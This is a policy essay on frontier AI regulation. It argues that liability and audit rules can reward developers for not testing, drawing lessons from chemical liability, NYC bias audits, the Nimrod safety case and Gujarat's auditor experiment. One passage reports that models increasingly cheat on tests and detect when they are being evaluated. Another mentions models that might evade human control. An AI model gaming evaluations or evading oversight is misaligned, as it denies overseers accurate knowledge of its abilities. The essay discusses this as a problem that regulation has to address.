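Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American liability law penalizes companies for finding out whether their products are harmful. Someone who falls ill after exposure to a chemical has to show that the chemical caused the illness, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research. A manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, but one that finds a long-term risk has produced evidence against itself. Wagner therefore thought it rational for manufacturers to "choose ignorance," and reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals then on the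 market.

Her argument is about harms that take years to appear, and she allows that it may not hold where injury is immediate or characteristic of a particular product. A cyberattack or an engineered outbreak would be sudden, so a developer could not count on the harm staying hidden for decades. But a court or regulator would still have to decide whether the model gave the attacker help that was unavailable elsewhere, and the best evidence would be a trial like the one in the second Heron report.

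Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, explained why ordinary fines don't solve the problem. The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the company's review.

In an invented example, a hidden problem does $100,000 of damage and costs $70,000 to fix. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of learning about it if the firm has investigated, since investigating creates records and witnesses, and a 20 percent chance if it hasn't. With a fine of $200,000, a firm that knows about the problem expects to pay $100,000 if it does nothing, so it will make the repair. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $40,000, which is less than the repair. It does better not to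 investigate even if investigating is free, although society would gain $30,000 from the repair. Pfaff and Sanchirico found a second disincentive. When a problem costs more to fix than the damage it does, finding it only makes the firm more likely to be punished.

The same reasoning applies to whistleblower protection. California's and Illinois's reporting channels help officials learn what a developer's tests found, but they also increase the legal risk of running a test that might go badly.

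The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to reduce this disincentive in 1995 by waiving the punitive part of fines for firms that found, disclosed and fixed their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what the firms disclosed. Reporting and record-keeping faults made up 91.5 percent of the violations under the policy, against 17.0 percent of those found through the agency's usual enforcement. The proposed fines also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious. However, a few very large cases dominate the count, including one telephone company that had failed to report batteries at 229 sites, and the policy excluded violations that caused serious harm. The data also can't show whether firms avoided looking for emissions or found them and kept quiet.

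AI developers have an extra reason to stop at the minimum because their own frameworks attach consequences to finding a dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's framework before February 2026, a model that crossed the next thresholds for weapons or for automated AI research would have required safeguards that the company doubted it could build in time, and therefore a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of that framework, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though outsiders can't easily check that. His account still matters because he had worked on the policy full time and was describing a company that scores better than its rivals on most outside gradings.

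His remedy was to remove the implied promise to pause, so that staff could report a high risk without stopping the company. This should make it easier to report risks honestly, but a finding now obliges the company to do less. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would give developers a different reason to avoid learning about problems, because it would punish a misleading statement in a model report only if the developer knew it was inaccurate.

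### What lawyers do with a vague duty

In the work on symbolic compliance discussed earlier, Edelman and Waldman both found companies turning vague legal duties into policies and paper trails. One reason is that a legal department must be able to show, perhaps years later, that the company complied, and a completed form with a date and signature does this easily. A laboratory trial is harder to defend, because its results may be bad and an opposing expert can always find fault with its design. Lawyers reviewing a draft framework also tend to remove any number the company might later fail to meet.

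Lawyers can influence the research as well. A letter from ten US senators to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2025), sets out claims by six whistleblowers that the company's legal staff altered and blocked studies of harm to young people, and used attorney-client privilege to conceal research. One reported reason was to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using its platforms. The researchers alleged that lawyers began screening sensitive work after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). In a statement quoted in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Meta said that its lawyers had long worked with research teams and that advising them on privilege was not controversial.

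No comparable account has emerged from a frontier developer's dangerous-capability team. The nearest public example of a narrow reading is OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also rejected that defence.

### When nobody is sure what a good test is

Thin assessments also have innocent causes. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new framework, it wrote that the science of evaluation can't yet give "dispositive answers". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models appeared before it ended.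 A developer may reasonably wonder whether such an expensive trial is worth running.

Models are becoming harder to test, and testing has been short of money. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when someone is evaluating them, which is known as evaluation awareness. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper, found very little investment in tests for dangerous capabilities compared with the budgets for building more capable models, and warned that a race between developers could leave testing undeveloped.

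A checker usually can't tell whether a thin report comes from honest uncertainty or from a wish not to know. Missing basics, such as the number of attempts, suggest the latter, because a developer can report them even when testing methods are immature. A developer that explains its doubts about method and still gives these details is probably struggling with a hard problem.

### Developers that go beyond the floor

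Some developers do more than any law requires, whereas Burnat and Davidson's vendor would never be more open than required. Anthropic adopted its framework in September 2023, before any of the laws described earlier, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within months. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards without establishing that its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. No American state law required the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported.

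Karnofsky says that Anthropic's public goal of resisting attempts to get around its safeguards gave staff in many departments a shared priority, and he believes the company would not have reached its present level of protection without it. After Anthropic published a detailed report on those safeguards, colleagues who proposed weakening something often heard that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to keep up the pressure now that the threat of a pause has gone. He also hopes outsiders will compare companies' risk reports, which would push weaker companies to improve.

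Liability may push in the same direction. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) presents it as a direct financial reason to look and test for risks before release. This contradicts Wagner only in part. A company has a strong reason to find out what its product does if it expects others to be able to prove it later, but if that proof would depend on the company's own records, it has a reason not to create them.

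Customers are a less reliable source of pressure. According to Karnofsky, they complain when filters block harmless requests, and some ask for exemptions. If stronger safeguards make a product less pleasant to use, the value of the sale, B, falls as mitigation rises, and the vendor has even less reason to act than in the model.

Reputation has a weakness too, because it depends on what outsiders can see. A developer that wants to look careful could publish a longer report instead of running a better test. Burnat and Davidson, drawing on the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, note that visible gestures can displace hidden effort when audiences judge only the gestures. They leave reputation out of their equations and say it could either add to enforcement or entrench symbolic compliance.

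Most of the evidence for voluntary effort also comes from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic, which has since replaced some of its firm commitments with nonbinding public goals. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the new policy forces its risk reports to be good, and he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. The pressure he relies on also works unevenly. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index face the same public comparison, yet four failed on risk assessment.

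## What to require: a document, a procedure or a demonstrated result

Public comparison changes how some developers behave but not others, so a legislature that wants all the large ones to test seriously has to impose a legal duty. It can require a developer to publish a plan, follow a set procedure, keep to its own plan, meet a standard written by someone else, or demonstrate a result. Most laws combine several of these. The American state AI laws mainly require developers to publish plans and keep to them, and the European Union adds an outside standard of rigour. The table shows how each duty might read for the imaginary model Heron.

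| Duty | Wording for Heron | What a checker needs | How the developer could comply and learn little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | "Publish a description of how you test for help with biological weapons" | The document | Describe a weak test accurately |
| Follow a procedure | "Consult two outside biologists and get the safety committee's approval before release" | Dates and signatures | Book the biologists for one afternoon |
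| Keep to your own plan | "Carry out every test in your published plan" | The plan and the company's records | Promise few tests |
| Meet an outside standard | "Run the state's question set with refusals removed and report the score" | The standard and the test records | Run the set long after every model has learned to answer it |
| Demonstrate a result | "Show that Heron raises beginners' completion rate on a stand-in protocol by less than 20 points" | The data, and experts who can judge it | Choose a stand-in that leaves out the hard step |

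### What speaks for each duty

Publishing a plan takes little effort, requires no expertise from the state, and lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI's framework was public. A procedure is easy to follow and enforce, and it works well where people already know that the steps prevent the harm. Pilots go through a checklist before take-off because engineers know what can happen if an item is forgotten. But nobody has shown that a committee's approval distinguishes safe AI models from dangerous ones.

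A rule that requires developers to follow their own plans fits each company and makes public statements legally binding, but it also rewards modest promises. An outside standard removes that reward because developers no longer set their own tests, and it makes their scores easier to compare.

The case against fixed standards is strongest where measurement methods change quickly, as they do here. A statute that had fixed a small token budget for testing would now lead every developer that complied to underestimate what its models can do. It would also give developers a legal reason to stop testing further, since they could answer any critic by pointing to the official test. And if lawmakers pick a bad test, every company makes the same mistake, whereas companies that use different methods might expose each other's errors.

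Some requirements stay useful much longer than others. A rule that names a benchmark may be useless within a year, but requirements to report the number of attempts, test with safeguards off and write down beforehand which score would change the developer's decision would still make sense for models not yet designed. Lawmakers can put these requirements in the statute and leave the choice of tests to an agency that can revise it.

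Requiring a demonstrated result comes closest to the purpose of the law and leaves the developer free to find a better or cheaper method. But it is hard to decide what counts as a result. An environmental inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but nobody can observe how often a model causes catastrophes, so a developer can only demonstrate a proxy, such as how often beginners complete a task. The state also needs people who can tell a good demonstration from a poor one.

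All of these duties have a record in other fields.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 prescribes the formula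 but does not require employers to reach any particular ratio.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes a search for the bias audits that New York City requires of employers that use certain automated hiring tools. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students looked for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered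 the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. Their sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

Employers also seem to have held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market break that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise against posting, because a bad ratio on the company's website would help anyone suing for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. Wagner described the same disincentive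 among chemical manufacturers.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report less favorable results from a later and larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*. They gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of their criticisms concern audits that followed the rules. The law lets an auditor use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which has nothing to do with how a tool treats real people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring.

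Missing information is a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selects *s* of them, and *x* further applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

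Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or about 27 percent, and their impact ratio against the men's 50 percent would be 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. The auditor would publish 0.8 in both cases. Among audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption, which is deliberately extreme. The share fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

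Even the prescribed formula did not give comparable numbers. A ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the selection rate of the most-selected group, but 54 percent of the audits had a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Someone still has to check how people apply an outside standard. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

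The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to check compliance, but mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's work up to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Its staff found one problem in 32 posted bias audits. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

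The department has accepted most of the recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget and more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner. Better enforcement should catch more missing notices and miscalculated ratios. But the department still can't use this law against an employer just because its tool has a terrible ratio, since the law requires an audit but no particular result.

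### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised a settlement over charges that Facebook had misled its users about privacy. The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and get an outside assessment of it every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments and concluded that, from February 2015 to February 2017, Facebook's controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' privacy.

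Within that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the maker of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The assessments had given no warning of the problem before it became a public scandal in 2018.

The 2012 order did require the assessor to explain why the controls were appropriate for a company of Facebook's size and activities, so its text included something like an adequacy review. But it specified little about how the assessor should judge this. An assessor could start from the controls management had chosen, accept much of management's account of them, and still satisfy the order.

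The Commission changed that in 2019, when it also imposed a $5 billion penalty. Under the new terms, the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch, and must report incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users. In 2023 the Commission reported that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and proposed still stricter terms, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, opposed. The new terms probably helped the assessor find those faults, but so did the record fine and far closer public attention that came with them.

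### Risk reports from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than either of these by requiring companies to deal with a risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services contribute to harms such as illegal content or damage to elections, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An independent auditor then checks the platforms. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes these as audits for "compliance", which makes them sound like the conformance audit in Illinois's AI law. But the depth of a compliance audit depends on the duty it checks, and a platform's auditor also has to consider whether its measures against a risk are effective.

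The platforms published their first risk reports and audits in late 2024, more than a year after the first assessments were due. Civil-society groups complained that these documents described policies and moderation at length but gave little data on whether those measures reduced harm. The groups also wanted more about the platforms' own design, such as the algorithms that choose what users see. Auditors did record failures to meet particular obligations.

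Much of the weakness seems to come from asking for a result that nobody knew how to demonstrate. An auditor can check whether a platform has a complaints form, but has no agreed method for measuring the platform's effect on an election, so companies and auditors describe activity instead. This was the first round of reports, and later ones may be better because the European Commission can give guidance and bring its own cases. A law that required AI developers to show that "systemic risk" was low, without specifying the evidence needed, would probably have much the same problem at first.

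### Two scores for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rates countries' laws separately from their results, which exposes laws that exist only on paper. Under rules it adopted in 2013, its evaluators rate each country's technical compliance, meaning whether its laws and institutions match the Task Force's 40 recommendations. They also rate its effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators pursue launderers and whether courts confiscate criminals' money.

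In 2022 the Task Force reported that about three-quarters of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, roughly double the share ten years earlier, but that many of those countries were still far from using the laws effectively. A parliament can pass a model statute in a few months, but getting results from it takes trained investigators, cooperative banks and courts that work.

The effectiveness ratings are rougher than the others. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so the evaluators have to judge from cases, statistics and interviews, and they publish their reasons. A country may have few prosecutions because it has little crime or because its police aren't looking. Similarly, a model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability or because the test failed to bring it out. The Task Force rates countries, not companies, but separate ratings would be easy to apply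 to AI developers. A reviewer could give a developer one mark for keeping its promises and another for whether its tests would catch a dangerous model, so that a good mark on the first could not hide a bad one on the second.

### The Nimrod safety case

Regulations made the most demanding duty in the table, the safety case, compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risks of using a system in a particular way are under control. The evidence can be of any kind, as long as the argument holds up.

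On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* recounts that BAE Systems wrote the first two parts and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

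Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years later. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the key dangers, and he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* gives the verdict as "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and says the document created a false sense of security. In that respect it was worse than no safety case, since people who know that nobody has checked may take more care.

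*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed. It left about 40 percent of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that killed the crew. Nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the safety case, and few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

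One cause was a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which made the work feel like paperwork. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it approves a model because last year's model had about the same scores and has done no visible harm. Money was another cause. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes budget cuts at the ministry and a target for its logistics organisation to cut output costs by 20 percent while the safety case was under way.

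Auditors did not make up for any of this. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. He noted that a former inspector had made the same complaint about the railways to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A conformance audit would still have been of some use on the Nimrod, because the company admitted failings in applying its own internal procedures in *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Nimrod needed checks on whether promises were kept and whether they were adequate, and neither was done properly.

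Defenders of safety cases, including Haddon-Cave, blame poor execution for their failures. He calls the method "invaluable" when used properly, and his remedies keep the duty but change how people carry it out. He wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", because people writing a safety case tend to start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then collect support for it. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also took up the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that organisations often have someone who can build the argument but nobody with the skill to attack it. In December 2009 the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009).

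The defence is right about the Nimrod, where a careful engineer could have seen that fuel might reach a hot pipe. But the same faults had appeared on the railways, so anyone drafting a law should expect poor execution and provide for it. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* concludes that safety cases are worthless unless safety is already part of an organisation's engineering and operations. A law can't bring that about by requiring a document. AI developers also have a harder task than BAE Systems had, because they understand much less about how their product could fail.

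### Disclosure as a first stage

Defenders of lighter laws can answer that nobody should expect the first statute to do everything, and New York's experience partly supports them. Outsiders learned that some auditors were using random scores only because the audits were published. The disclosures also gave researchers enough evidence to specify what a better law should contain.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding that evidence, because the city keeps no central collection and employers post the audits wherever they like. Some employers erased the old audit by posting the new year's audit at the same web address. The researchers could not find the date of the tool's first use in 86 percent of the audits, although the law requires it. They recommend a public archive run by the enforcing agency, a standard machine-readable format, and version numbers that show whether two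 audits concern the same tool. None of these would be expensive to include in an AI law, and they largely determine whether people learn anything from its disclosure stage.

The other weakness of a first stage is that the second may never follow. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. It rates the law only "partial" on three, "vague" on five and "absent" on two. The analysis faults SB 53 for requiring disclosure of intentions where the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Some of the low marks are irrelevant, since the framework also covers matters such as intellectual property in training data, which SB 53 was never meant to regulate. But the analysis also notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would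 have banned some deployments, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

Disclosure may come first because it is what a legislature can pass. In that case, the drafters should write the next stage into the same act, with a date or an event that starts it, as Illinois did for its audits. Otherwise reformers will have to win the argument again, against companies that have by then built their compliance departments around the lighter disclosure duty.

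### Conformance or adequacy: two ways to draft the duty

For AI, the most important drafting choice is whether the outside checker asks only if the developer kept to its plan, or also if the plan was any good. A weak duty could read like this:

> A large developer shall publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to assessing catastrophic risk. Each year an auditor shall report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework.

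The thin Heron report would satisfy this. A stronger duty could read:

The rules should require a large developer to determine, before it releases a frontier model or puts it to wide internal use, how much the model would help each kind of attacker on the agency's published list cause mass harm, compared with what that attacker could do without it. The developer must test the model with its safeguards removed and with at least the resources the attacker would have. Before testing, it must file with the agency the results that would show the model has reached a capability threshold. An independent reviewer must then give two separate conclusions, with reasons, on whether the developer did what its framework promised and whether the framework, if followed, would keep the risk acceptably low. The reviewer may choose its own tests, must not rely mainly on the developer's statements, and must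 state what it could not determine. A conclusion lapses when the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards in a way that could alter the conclusion.

Because the first clause lists the attackers, companies can't decide for themselves which threats matter, the way New York's employers decide whether their tools are covered. The clause names no benchmark, so the agency can revise its guidance on methods without a new statute. The thin Heron report would not satisfy the second clause, because the developer tested only the version for sale and had not said what score it would consider worrying. The separate conclusions in the third clause follow the Task Force, and the limit on relying on the developer's word follows the 2019 Facebook order.

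Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose several of the same ideas in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of "simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions no longer apply, because a change to a model can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could expect more business from such a law, which is a reason to examine the details closely. But the central point does not depend on their proposal, since Cullen's inquiry had heard the same complaint about railway audits a quarter of a century earlier.

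A company's lawyers would object that they can't know whether a reviewer will find their plan adequate, and that failing to predict someone's opinion should not count as breaking the law. Reviewing the plan before the developer trains its next model mostly solves this problem, because the developer can fix a vague promise while that is still easy, and then knows which tests it has to run. But a reviewer who has approved a plan has some stake in defending it later, so a different reviewer should look at the results.

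Deciding how much risk counts as "acceptably low" is harder, and SaferAI's grading showed that developers have been especially poor at it. If the statute doesn't set a level, the reviewer will choose one or quietly adopt the developer's. An elected legislature is better placed to set the level, or at least to tell an agency to set it in public. A rough figure that people can argue about would improve on the vague thresholds most companies use now.

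Reviewers and methods are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A law that demanded certainty would therefore lead reviewers to certify what they could not honestly certify. For this reason, the stronger wording requires the reviewer to state what it could not determine. A drafter might also limit adequacy reviews to the few largest developers until there are more reviewers, as the FRONTIER Act would.

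The duty can be stronger for some dangers than for others. For biological weapons, a developer can run a trial with beginners and a harmless protocol, so a law can reasonably require a demonstrated result, even if that result is sometimes ambiguous. For a model that might evade human control, there is no agreed test, and the attacker list in the first clause would not apply. A duty to demonstrate safety there would invite another Nimrod safety case. Until better tests exist, a law would produce more honest information by requiring the developer to report what it tried, which failures it found and what it can't rule out, and by letting the reviewer call that record inadequate.

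## Who should choose, pay and admit the tester

A reviewer who judges whether a developer's tests were good enough may soften the verdict if the developer decides who gets the next contract. A law can reduce that risk by specifying who chooses and pays the tester, and who admits the tester to the profession and to the developer's premises. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An experiment with factories in western India provides the best evidence on what happens when that changes.

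### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, the plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants leaving the plant, and send the readings to the state pollution regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

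*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the pollution readings unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

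With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions. They picked 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
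- Engineering colleges carried out backchecks, or second measurements, on a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

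The researchers also backchecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, to see how honest the auditors' reports were. For particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7 percent of readings over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

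The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. It was incomplete, since 39 percent of the particulate readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

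About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Part of this difference comes from extreme readings at a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping those readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reason to think the readings were genuine. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

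That pattern matches the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate readings changed a plant's behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, because reported pollution at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else could have caused part of the jump.

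Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would keep attracting clients, even if an occasional backcheck caught it. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low still couldn't afford to take the measurements. A legislator who copies only one of the changes therefore can't count on the same result. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

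### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. In AI, by contrast, only a handful of companies are large frontier developers under the American laws, and few organisations can test whether a model would help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If three qualified teams serve six developers, they will keep meeting the same clients, and assigning them at random won't do much to prevent cosy relationships. It would still prevent a developer from dismissing a team that reported bad results, which may matter more. Where auditors need a long time to get to know a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than one year.

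Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than it was in Gujarat. A tester at a frontier developer may see unreleased models, security arrangements and ways around safeguards. The developer therefore needs some right to object to a tester, such as one that also works for a rival. But unless the law limits the grounds for objecting, the developer can keep objecting until it gets the tester it wants.

Random backchecks are also less likely to catch a tester who does few assessments. If an auditor files false figures for ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20 percent chance of a backcheck, the chance that all ten escape is 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11 percent. At the same backcheck rate, a tester that examines one frontier model a year has an 80 percent chance of escaping. The state would do better to check part of every assessment. If the testers of the imaginary model Heron ran 50 tasks and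 invented the results for ten of them, a second team that repeated ten tasks at random would have about an 8 percent chance of missing all the invented ones.

The hardest difference is that two honest AI testers may not get similar scores from the same model, as METR's and Anthropic's results on RE-Bench suggest, whereas two honest people with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney. A bonus for agreeing with the backcheck could therefore punish a tester who was better at drawing out what the model can do. A bonus for finding danger would instead encourage testers to overstate it.

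A second team could avoid this by doing two separate jobs. It could repeat some of the original runs with the same model version, prompts and token budget, to check whether the first team reported honestly. It could then try to get more out of the model with its own methods, to check whether the first team tried hard enough. Only the repeated runs should affect the first team's pay or licence, and even then one mismatch proves little, because a model's results vary from run to run.

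### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American aviation has taken the opposite approach to the experiment in Gujarat. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. This makes sense because they know the aircraft best and the agency could never hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this while the 737 MAX was being developed, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

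The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. The early version worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

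The safety assessment did not reflect the changes, and an international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing had not updated the documents it gave the FAA. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version but that key certification engineers did not. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

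The same thing could happen with an AI model that a developer continues to train after testing. A tester inside the company may know about the change, but that doesn't protect the public if the regulator is still relying on an old assessment. Inside testers should therefore be required to report changes directly to the regulator.

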